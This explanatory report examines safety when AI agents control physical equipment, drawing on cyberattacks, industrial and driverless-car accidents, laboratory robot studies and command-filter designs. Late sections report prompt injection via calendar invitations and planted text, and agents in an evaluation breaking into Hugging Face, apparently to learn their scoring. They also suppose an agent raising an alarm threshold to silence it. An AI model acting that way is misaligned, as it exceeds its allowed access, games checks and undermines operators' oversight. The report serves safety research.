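On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck wind farms, solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the devices that grid operators use to monitor and control each site remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. The attackers had enough access that they might also have interrupted generation, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

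In two cases, the attackers also disabled relays that protect electrical equipment by detecting and isolating faults. This left the equipment with less protection, though nothing suggests that a fault occurred while the relays were disabled. Following the manufacturer's installation instructions would have closed the account that the attackers used.

The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders stole sensitive information about its operations and later tried to erase data across its network, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior Polish minister said afterwards that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's technical findings support a less serious account, at least for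 the electricity grid.

At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers did affect the process. They stopped several PLCs and set passwords to lock the operators out, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the operators began this work at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

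Backups were enough because the turbine had stopped without breaking. The attackers apparently stopped the process rather than driving it into a dangerous condition, so the case provides little evidence of how well the plant's protective equipment would have handled harmful setpoints.

In July 2026, Britain and the European Union attributed the December attacks to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). CERT Polska did not name a culprit in its later analysis of the smaller plant.

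### Would better security have been enough?

These attacks all began with unauthorised access, which may suggest that the victims needed only better information security.

Better security would probably have prevented most of these attacks. Abrams and Weiss found that Maroochy Shire had no cybersecurity defences, policies or procedures. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers got in through a device that still had its factory password, and CERT Polska's main recommendations include changing such passwords and blocking communication between unrelated devices. At the larger plant, a security product stopped the attack.

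Natanz is a harder case for this view. Langner argues that separating networks could not have kept Stuxnet out, because contractors had legitimate access to the plant's most sensitive equipment. Antivirus companies failed to recognise the early version for about six years after receiving a sample. Security patches would not have solved the problem either, because at the controller level the attackers mostly used features the manufacturer had deliberately built in. Langner also warned in 2013 that the reliability features of safety systems were never designed to withstand a cyberattack, and in 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia.

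Confidentiality also mattered more than the physical results suggest, because the attackers needed to know their targets. The early version of Stuxnet depended on such exact knowledge of the plant that, according to Langner, it would have stopped working when Iran changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade. Albright and colleagues point out that its makers apparently knew which motor drives the plant used, which even the international inspectors did not know. In Poland, intruders took information from the larger plant months before the attack and explored the smaller one for a week. Better protection of plant drawings, controller settings and hazard analyses might have made these attacks harder to prepare. It would have helped less against Boden, who had learned the sewerage system by helping to install it.

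No AI agent caused any of these attacks. People chose the targets and wanted the damage, so the attacks are a poor guide to how often an agent would give a harmful command. They are better evidence of what happens once equipment receives one. The attackers also had to obtain access and learn how the plant worked, whereas an agent that runs equipment is given both by its owner, as Hofmann and colleagues did for the model in the wire-coating machine.

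Stronger login checks would have kept most of these intruders out, but they would not have made the commands any safer. Some victims had trouble recognising the sabotage. Maroochy Shire's engineers at first blamed installation errors and reinstalled the software. At the smaller Polish plant, the turbine stopped during maintenance, and the staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

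## Accidents in plants, robots and driverless cars with no intruder

Staff at the smaller Polish plant wrongly blamed a contractor's engineers, but their guess was reasonable, because equipment also causes serious harm when nobody has broken in and every command comes from an authorized person or program. Investigators have studied several such accidents closely enough to show which safeguards failed and why.

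### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir, then lets the water flow back down through turbines when demand for electricity is high. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water, so it would overflow unless the pumps stopped in time. On 14 December 2005, the last pump stopped too late and the reservoir overflowed.

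Two reports explain why. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams, wrote *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006). *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) gives the conclusions of an independent panel of engineers.

A PLC calculated the water level from pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir. The pressure gave the depth of water above each sensor, and the calculation added the height of the sensor itself:

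water level = height of the sensor + depth of water above it

The program treated the sensors' height as fixed. When the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir with a waterproof membrane in 2004, it avoided piercing the membrane with bolts, so the pipes that held the sensors had no firm anchor. The pipes came loose and bowed sideways, which pulled the sensors upwards. If a sensor rises by a metre, it has a metre less water above it, so the program calculates a level that is a metre too low. By December 2005 the error was about 1.2 metres.

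The PLC was allowed to run the pumps until the calculated water level reached a set limit. Operators at a distant control centre could also stop the pumps, and at 5:15 that morning one of them stopped the last pump just before the level reached the automatic limit. According to the reading, the water was a metre below the lowest point of the wall, but it was already running over the top.

Two backup probes should have prevented this by stopping the pumps if water touched them. The table compares their positions with the other levels that mattered.

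| Level | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Reading when the operator stopped the last pump | 100 cm below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump, based on the same reading | 91 cm below |
| Lower and upper probes as first installed in 2004 | 30 cm and 24 cm below |
| Lower probe on the day | About 12 cm above |
| Highest actual water level, by the panel's estimates | 12 to 20 cm above |
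| Upper probe on the day | About 21 cm above |

Someone had raised both probes so far that the reservoir would overflow before the water touched either of them. Hendron and colleagues count 33 panels of the wall that were lower than the upper probe, and they infer that whoever set it had not realised this. They could not establish when or why the probes were moved. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*, the state's utility commission concluded that the probes were moved a year before the collapse.

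The PLC program had also changed. After some false alarms, a contractor made it ignore a probe until the probe had been wet for 60 seconds. At first, either probe could stop the pumps, but from February 2005 the program required both. Suppose that each probe independently fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it. The chance that the pumps keep running is then:

- if either probe can stop them, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
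- if both probes must get wet, 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50

On the day of the collapse, the lower probe probably got wet, but the upper one stayed dry, so the pump kept running. FERC calculates that if the lower probe alone had stopped the pump after a 10-second delay, it would have kept at least another 9 cm of water from going over the wall. AmerenUE later found that a variable name missing two letters had also disconnected one of the two pumps from the probes. That pump had already stopped, so the mistake did no harm.

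AmerenUE's staff and contractors made these changes using legitimate access to the PLC. The plant had no formal procedure for reviewing, testing or documenting them.

The plant's staff had several warnings. In September 2005, wind drove waves over the wall, and someone compared the sight to Niagara Falls in an internal email. Two days later, staff found the water about 10 cm from the top although the reading was normal, and they added 12 cm to the readings to compensate. In October they discovered the bent pipes, realized the readings were too low and reduced the automatic limit by 60 cm. They planned to repair the pipes in the spring, but the pipes moved further before then.

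The night before the collapse, the water-level readings did not match the pumping. Two pumps normally raised the water by 30 cm in about 8 minutes, so 20 minutes of pumping should have added 75 cm, but the reading rose by only 30 cm. The system recorded this rate but had no alarm for implausible rates.

The overflow washed away the rock beneath the wall, and about 5.3 billion litres of water ran down the mountain in 25 minutes. It destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, whose family of five was inside. They all survived, though the three small children spent weeks in hospital. The park attracts nearly 250,000 visitors a year, but few people were there before dawn in December.

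The panel concluded that a spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the collapse. Such a spillway would not have depended on the sensors, the probes or the PLC program.

### The Bellingham pipeline

Taum Sauk's control system worked from a false reading, while the main problem with the one at Bellingham, Washington, was that it stopped responding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported its findings in *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

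The Olympic Pipe Line Company controlled its pipelines through supervisory software on two identical computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. At about 3 pm on 10 June 1999, an employee added new records to the database while the system was running the pipeline. The backup computer automatically copied the changes. Within minutes, the main computer began to log errors.

Meanwhile, a controller was switching a delivery of gasoline from one destination to another. The pressure in the pipeline rose, which was normal, and the controller gave the usual command to relieve it by starting another pump downstream. The controller had permission to give this command, and it was the right one, but the computer did not carry it out.

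The pressure then triggered a valve at the entrance to the Bayview terminal. The terminal's pipes could not withstand as much pressure as the pipeline, so the company had installed three devices to protect them, according to a letter from the NTSB. This valve was one of the three, and it closed as designed. But it also blocked the gasoline coming down the pipeline, and in about a minute the pressure upstream rose from 15 to 103 bar. The pipe burst where a construction crew had damaged it five years earlier.

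The controller did not know about the rupture and restarted the pipeline about 45 minutes later, which released a third of the total spill. In all, about 900,000 litres of gasoline escaped into a creek and caught fire. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died, and eight other people were injured.

The computer problem is only one of the five causes the NTSB lists. An undamaged pipe would probably have survived the pressure. Olympic had inspection data that justified digging up the damaged section, but did not dig it up. A relief valve at the terminal, which should have released excess pressure, was wrongly configured and unreliable. As a result, the entrance valve had closed 41 times in the previous six months. Each time, the controllers had kept the pressure below the level that later burst the pipe. The company did not treat these closures as abnormal, because the entrance valve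 was working as designed.

The investigators could not reproduce the computer failure but concluded that the database work probably caused it. They found no evidence of an intrusion, although the system had no firewall, outsiders could reach it through a dial-in modem, and all authorised users shared one login.

The Bellingham accident involved a failure of information security in one sense, because the control system lost availability. Separate accounts might have helped by limiting how much of the computer's capacity one task could use. The NTSB thought working computers would probably have let the controller prevent the rupture. But the damaged pipe and the faulty relief valve would have remained, and the next closure of the entrance valve might have exposed them.

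### Deaths involving robots

The dangerous conditions at Taum Sauk and Bellingham took hours or minutes to develop, but an industrial robot can kill someone in a single movement. Its safety therefore depends heavily on keeping people out of its reach or detecting them when they enter it.

According to a 1987 Michigan appeal opinion by Judge Sullivan, Robert Williams, a Ford worker, entered the third level of a robotic storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction. Accounts of the case report that part of an automated machine for moving stored items hit him from behind. The machine had permission to travel through the storage racks, and it continued its normal work while he was in its path. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million from the manufacturer, Litton Industries, after the family argued that the machine lacked adequate safety devices, such as a signal to warn of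 its approach. A court case decides who is liable, so it is weaker evidence about the engineering than an accident investigation.

In November 2023, a man in his 40s in South Korea was also killed while checking a faulty robot. He worked for the company that had installed the robot, which lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets at a packaging plant in Goseong. Problems with the robot's sensor had delayed a test run, and he was checking the sensor before the test, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*. Police said the robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt (CBS News, 2023). He died of head and chest injuries.

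The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) reports that the robot apparently failed to distinguish the worker from a box. According to SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death*, however, police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a problem with the machine. Both could be true, because a robot that grips whatever its sensor registers as a box can grip a person within its reach if someone leaves the power on during an inspection. These reports date from the first days after the death, so their explanations are provisional.

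Such deaths appear to be rare. Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83%. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and many of those victims were doing maintenance, as Williams and the South Korean worker were.

Layne's count leaves out any workplace death whose description mentioned only a "machine", because the search looked for words related to robots. The study also doesn't give the risk per robot or per hour of work, which would require knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* says that about 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, but that may only be because most robots are there. None of these figures separates robots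 that use AI from those that repeat a fixed movement.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars cannot rely on fences to keep people away, so they have to recognise whatever is on the road. They do this largely with machine learning, in which software learns to classify objects from examples.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had permission to drive itself with a human operator at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

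The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. At roughly 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. Volvo, the manufacturer, had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving.

This left the human operator as the main protection, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators contributed.

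On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car, which had permission to drive without anyone inside, braked hard but hit her as well, and then stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and engineers from the consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. They found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to such a collision by pulling over, out of the way of traffic, so it moved off again and dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

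California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

In November 2026, several driverless Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway in California that was closed for construction, and one tried to pass the police cars that were blocking traffic. No injuries were reported. Waymo had permission to operate on freeways, but this did not make it safe to enter the closed stretch. In response, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips across the country but continued to operate on city streets.

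The same company has a strong safety record overall. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The freeway incident is consistent with this record, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still respond badly to an unusual situation, especially one too rare to affect the average.

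### Causes the accidents have in common

The accidents at Taum Sauk, Tempe and San Francisco all involved a wrong model of the physical situation, a common source of accidents according to Leveson's theory. So did the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Evidence that contradicted the model was often available. On the morning before the Taum Sauk collapse, a pressure gauge in the power station showed a level 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir sensors did, but the control system did not use the gauge to determine the level. In San Francisco, one of the Cruise car's cameras had the woman's legs in view while she was under the car, but the driving system did not use this evidence.

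Some protective systems also failed for the same reasons as the controls they were supposed to back up, and others had been turned off or removed. At Bellingham, the backup computer copied the database changes that had probably disabled the main one. Taum Sauk's probes were separate from its pressure sensors, but they depended on the same PLCs, so a change to the program could make them less effective. Uber turned off an independent braking system. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had removed hardware safeguards and relied on software.

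To avoid false alarms, Taum Sauk added a 60-second delay and Uber a one-second delay, so that a brief signal would not stop the equipment unnecessarily. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, and a reservoir whose pumps trip whenever a wave touches a probe is hard to operate. But a delay is safe only if it leaves enough time to prevent the harm. One second was too long in Uber's Tempe crash. At Taum Sauk, one pump raised the water by only about 2 cm in 60 seconds, so the delay mattered much less than the height of the probes.

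In two of the accidents, an action meant to make the situation safer made it worse. The valve at Bellingham closed to protect the terminal and sent the pressure back into a damaged pipe, and the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, and the valve had closed 41 times without a rupture. Whether these actions were safe depended on facts that the equipment did not check, such as the condition of the pipe or what was under the car. At Taum Sauk, by contrast, stopping the pumps earlier would have been safe.

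### How far the accidents apply to AI agents

The control systems at Taum Sauk and Bellingham were conventional automation, which follows rules written by people. The storage machine that killed Williams was too, and the South Korean robot probably was, although its sensor may have used some form of learned recognition. The cars combined learned software with programmed rules. Learned software misclassified Herzberg, but programmed rules imposed the one-second delay at Tempe and made the Cruise car pull over. Better recognition and better rules would each have helped in both cases.

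None of these accidents involved an AI agent of the kind that Hofmann and colleagues connected to a coating machine. The plant accidents are still relevant because an agent would depend on the same sensors, valves and backup systems as a human operator. An agent that saw only the level reading at Taum Sauk would probably have stopped the last pump about when the operator did. The accidents are therefore good evidence that a permitted command based on the available information can cause a disaster.

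These accidents do not show that an agent would do worse than people. An agent that monitored the pumps as well as the water level might have noticed that the water was rising too slowly, or compared the reading with the gauge in the power station. A few lines of PLC code could have done this too. But an agent with permission to edit the PLC program, and instructions to reduce false alarms, could have made the same changes as the contractor, each of which would have looked like routine maintenance.

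The car accidents resemble accidents an AI agent might cause more closely in one respect, because a learned model's interpretation of a scene affected what the machine did. But driving software does one job, and Waymo's has driven hundreds of millions of miles. A language model that operates a pump or a coating machine has no comparable record, so neither Waymo's low injury rate nor the death in Tempe is a sound basis for estimating how often one would cause harm.

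## How AI agents behave when given control of equipment

Most of what researchers know about language-model agents that operate equipment comes from simulations and laboratory experiments. In these tests, the newest models complete some physical tasks without special training. They also create hazards with equipment they have full permission to use and carry out many dangerous requests.

### Two heaters and a fan

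*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an agent that controlled two small heaters at Imperial College London. The agent had to keep their average temperature at a target while a fan constantly cooled one of them to imitate a faulty part. In each cycle, a language model proposed a power for each heater. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target and whether both powers were between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a proposal failed either check, the model generated another, up to a fixed number of attempts, after which the system applied the best proposal it had.

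On the real heaters, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to an error's size, duration and rate of change. In a simulation of the same heaters, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees, compared with 0.21 for the PID controller. Four other models had errors between 0.82 and 2.12 degrees in the simulation.

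Vyas and Mercangöz call this similar to PID control. That is reasonable for the real heaters, but in the simulation GPT-3.5's error was three times as large. They measured average error but did not count how many runs failed. Their timing data cover 53 decisions on the real heaters and 148 in simulation.

On the real equipment, the model took 34 seconds on average to make a decision, and up to 73. The heaters kept running on the previous command in the meantime, so the temperatures drifted away from the ones the model was reasoning about, and it needed more rounds of correction. This problem was much harder to see in the simulation, where the researchers could pause the heaters while the model worked.

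The models also made mistakes in physics. One gave both heaters equal power without accounting for which was already hotter, and the hotter one overheated. Another ignored heat lost to the air. In one comparison, the simulated temperature rose by about 0.5 degrees between the 3rd and the 30th second, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees. With heaters this small, such mistakes result in a poorly controlled temperature, but they would matter much more in a reactor that can overheat. All of these models are now several generations old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models. The delay is more relevant to current models, because a process keeps changing while any model computes its response.

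In a separate test, the models had to plan a route from a faulty operating state back to normal operation, using a map of which states can follow which. Vyas and Mercangöz generated 20 random maps in each of ten sizes. GPT-4o's first route was valid for 80% to 100% of the maps, depending on their size, and it always found a valid route within five corrections. A small version of Meta's Llama found valid routes for only 30% of the maps in the two largest sizes, even with corrections. The maps did not include physics, so a valid route shows that the model can plan, but not that a real plant could follow the route.

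### From controller to supervisor

A year later, researchers from the same laboratory gave the model a smaller role. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider language models unsuitable as direct controllers because the models may invent component names, propose impossible actions or ignore actuator limits.

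In the tutorial's design, conventional controllers run the plant. When a fault occurs, a language model proposes a different operating mode or setpoint, and separate software checks the proposal before it reaches the equipment. If the model runs out of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial advises against using a language model where fixed rules already cover the possible faults or where the process needs a response within milliseconds. It includes two simulated plants for testing the design but reports no trial results, so it does not show how often the model's proposals would be good.

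There is some theory behind this division of work. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes while a fast controller keeps the equipment stable. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance, like a gust of wind acting on an aircraft. Suppose that the model chooses a setpoint that differs from the best one by some error. Then

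change in the controller's output ≤ controller's sensitivity × error in the setpoint

The heater controller from the first section applies 5% of full power for each degree the temperature is below the target. If the model sets the target 2 degrees too high, the power rises by at most 5% × 2 = 10% of full power. If the loop is stable without the model and the model's errors stay small, the temperature should stay near the right value.

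The second condition is difficult to meet because it requires knowing how likely the model is to make an error larger than any given size, and a model that drops a decimal point can be wrong by a factor of ten. Du and Chan call their argument a design template rather than a theorem, and they regard the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Even a proof of stability would not fully establish safety, since a controller can hold a reactor steadily at a dangerous temperature.

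### Moving a robot

A model controlling a robot has less time to think than one controlling a heater. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. When the models directly commanded a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did best.

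Legged robots were even harder to control. Controlling their joints directly would require about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands. Even then, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the ground. The models did far better at manipulation when they supervised a separately trained controller that moved the joints, although this usually worked less well than the controller alone.

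Direct control has since improved quickly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. The model succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials, or 22.5%, which put it ahead of all 40 specialised robot-control models on the benchmark's public ranking. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of its trials. GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks that depend on understanding what the objects mean, but its success rate on tasks that require precision was only 4%.

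Most ways of failing to stack a bowl are harmless, so the 77.5% failure rate does not measure how often actions were dangerous. Some failures can cause harm, though, and a few of the recorded ones came from poor awareness of the surroundings. In one case, the arm knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block.

### Judging physical danger

Better motor skills would not help a robot judge whether it should carry out a task at all. An arm can avoid every obstacle and still lower a phone into a bowl of water. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV benchmarks to test whether models recognise this kind of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the original version, which includes questions based on records of real injuries, and a method for automatically generating written safety rules for robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025),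 which describes the company's robot models, reports results on such questions but also states that the models need safety-critical controllers beneath them to handle matters such as contact forces.

The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests whether models can judge the risk of injury from text and images, obey the physical limits of a particular robot, and notice danger as it develops in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the benchmark showed that models understood danger better in text than in video, that none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and that the smaller models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The last result is a safety concern because a robot near people needs answers quickly and may therefore have to rely on a smaller model.

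Google DeepMind released a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says it measures, among other things, whether an agent refuses unsafe tool calls. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model released with ASIMOV-Agentic stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. This behaviour is useful but does not replace a protective system. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

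A model can answer a question about danger correctly and still act dangerously, so other groups have tested models on working robots. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a real two-armed robot and tested each model 20 times on each of four unsafe instructions, for a total of 480 trials. One instruction was to stab a baby doll, though the wording did not name the doll. Four of the six models refused in most trials.

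The other instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these in more than one trial in 20. The models apparently recognised an act that looks violent much more readily than a risk of fire or electric shock, although a fire is the greater danger to anyone in the room. These figures cover only refusals, so a model whose arm tried to pick up the can and dropped it would count as not refusing.

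*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hazards, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. Some of the requests are dangerous. Others are harmless, but the obvious way to carry them out is dangerous, such as moving a drink over a laptop. In the rest, something unexpected happens, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The table shows how often each model caused harm without added safeguards.

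| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | Harmful runs on a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 of 276 (9%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 276 (11%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 of 276 (18%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 169 of 276 (61%) | Not tested, because it moved the arm unpredictably |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 (77%) |

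"Harm" here includes potential harm, such as moving a knife above someone's hand without touching it. The researchers chose the tasks because they are hazardous, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. Thirteen runs is also a very small sample, so a model that causes harm in 2 of them could plausibly have a true rate on such tasks anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

A low rate of harm can also mean that the robot did very little. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed only 28% of them safely. On the real arm, the language models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all failed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or to hand someone a small knife, and in many trials they never began. In simulation, the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks. Zhu and colleagues call this difference between real and simulated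 trials a human-presence gap. Simulation can therefore mislead in either direction, since a model may be more cautious on real equipment as well as clumsier.

### Unsafe actions with valid access

In all of these trials, the agent had permission to operate the equipment. An agent with permission can still act unsafely if it is wrong about the state of the process, misreads an instruction, follows hostile text in its ordinary input, or pursues a goal beyond its task.

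An agent can misjudge the state of a process by failing to notice something that matters. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* describes requests that are routine in most settings but dangerous in the one the agent faces. For example, a user asks the agent to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Three OpenAI models, running in the company's Codex software, reached an unsafe outcome in 71% to 100% of the simulated cases with a well-meaning user. No model declined or asked for confirmation first in any of the recorded trials. Current models can also misjudge how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, outperforming competing models.

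AI agents can misread an instruction, as with the wrong signs in Hofmann and colleagues' bench test, or read a requirement and then fail to apply it. In the route-planning test at Imperial College, several models kept proposing routes they had been told to avoid. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, a user mentioned a pear allergy, and in the next round Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the user's plate.

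An agent can encounter hostile text in material it has to read for its job, so an attacker needs no access to the equipment. In a 2025 demonstration, hostile text in a calendar invitation caused an AI assistant to operate devices in a home.

Studies disagree on how well current models resist text planted by an attacker. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* reports that such text produced the attacker's intended result in 82% to 91% of cases. Zhu and colleagues saw only one attack succeed against models other than GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, the two weakest they tested. The results may differ because of where the text appeared. Some agents in the first study had to process emails or software updates to do their work, while Zhu and colleagues' examples put the text on objects in front of the robot. The first study's rates also appear to be based on about 11 cases per model, so one different outcome would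 change a rate by about 9 percentage points.

More reasoning did not make the agents in that study safer. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of all cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 94% at its highest, probably because a more capable agent completes more of the tasks it attempts. These figures include cases in which the user wanted harm, and some of the outcomes, such as offensive drawings, would not injure anyone.

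An agent that tries to cause harm may still fail. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that agents sustained a harmful objective in 75 of 240 trials on real controllers with simulated processes, so access alone did not determine the physical result.

An agent may also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. According to the independent evaluator METR (2026), OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, apparently to learn how the evaluators scored them. That attack was purely digital, and neither Zhu and colleagues' benchmark nor the one in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* has a category for this behaviour, so their results do not show how often it would occur with equipment. A comparable physical case might be an agent that has to keep a tank's alarm from sounding and raises the alarm threshold to do so.

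### Damage and use outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing language-model agents on real robots after GPT-6 Astra's unsafe actions damaged hardware. In physical trials by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the camera on the robot's wrist. Zhu and colleagues advise against using either model in physical experiments. Part of the harm came from unstable movement, so better judgement about which tasks to accept would not have prevented all of it.

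Evidence from working sites is more limited. The agents at the Korean air-handling plant changed real setpoints, but within software limits, so the results reflect those limits as well as the model. Hofmann and colleagues' coating machine likewise ran routines that engineers had already stored in its PLC. Neither case shows what a language model would do with unrestricted control of a hazardous process.

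Injury statistics cannot fill the gap yet. Layne's count of robot deaths in the United States ends in 2017, before any of these agents existed. Laboratory trials are too few to replace such statistics, even if every one of them goes well. When an event never occurs in a number of independent trials, statisticians can usually rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 divided by that number. For 500 trials without an injury, that gives

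3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%, or about 1 in 167

A packaging robot that lifts a box every ten seconds makes 167 lifts in less than half an hour.

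## Software that checks each command before it reaches the equipment

Trials can rarely show that an agent is safe enough on its own, so engineers can put a command filter between the agent and the equipment. The filter receives each command, usually with current sensor readings. It compares them with written rules or a model of how the equipment behaves, and allows, changes or blocks the command.

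*LabGuard* (2026) describes a filter that turns a laboratory's written safety rules into automatic checks. If a robot is about to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, the filter blocks the transfer. The filter in *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, can reject an unsafe command or replace it with a safe halt. It can also change a command to bring it within limits, but only in ways that the designers have explicitly authorised. This restriction is sensible because carrying out a changed command can be worse than doing nothing. For example, a robot that moves a cup half the planned distance and then lets go may drop it on the floor.

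A filter based on written rules can miss a hazard that nobody wrote down. The system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) partly addresses this by asking the user to describe any hazardous task that its library does not cover. The system must still recognise that the task is hazardous, and its results on real robots are only qualitative. Another approach, from control engineering, is to calculate whether the equipment could still avoid harm after carrying out the command.

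### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that delivers morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify that a patient in severe pain will make only safe requests, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The same applies to equipment that takes commands from an AI agent, because nobody can verify that the agent will send only safe commands.

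Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an algorithm for deciding which controller to use:

1. The complex controller, such as an agent, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the equipment would reach by carrying out the command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the equipment safe from that state, the command goes through unchanged.
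4. Otherwise, the equipment receives the simple controller's command instead.

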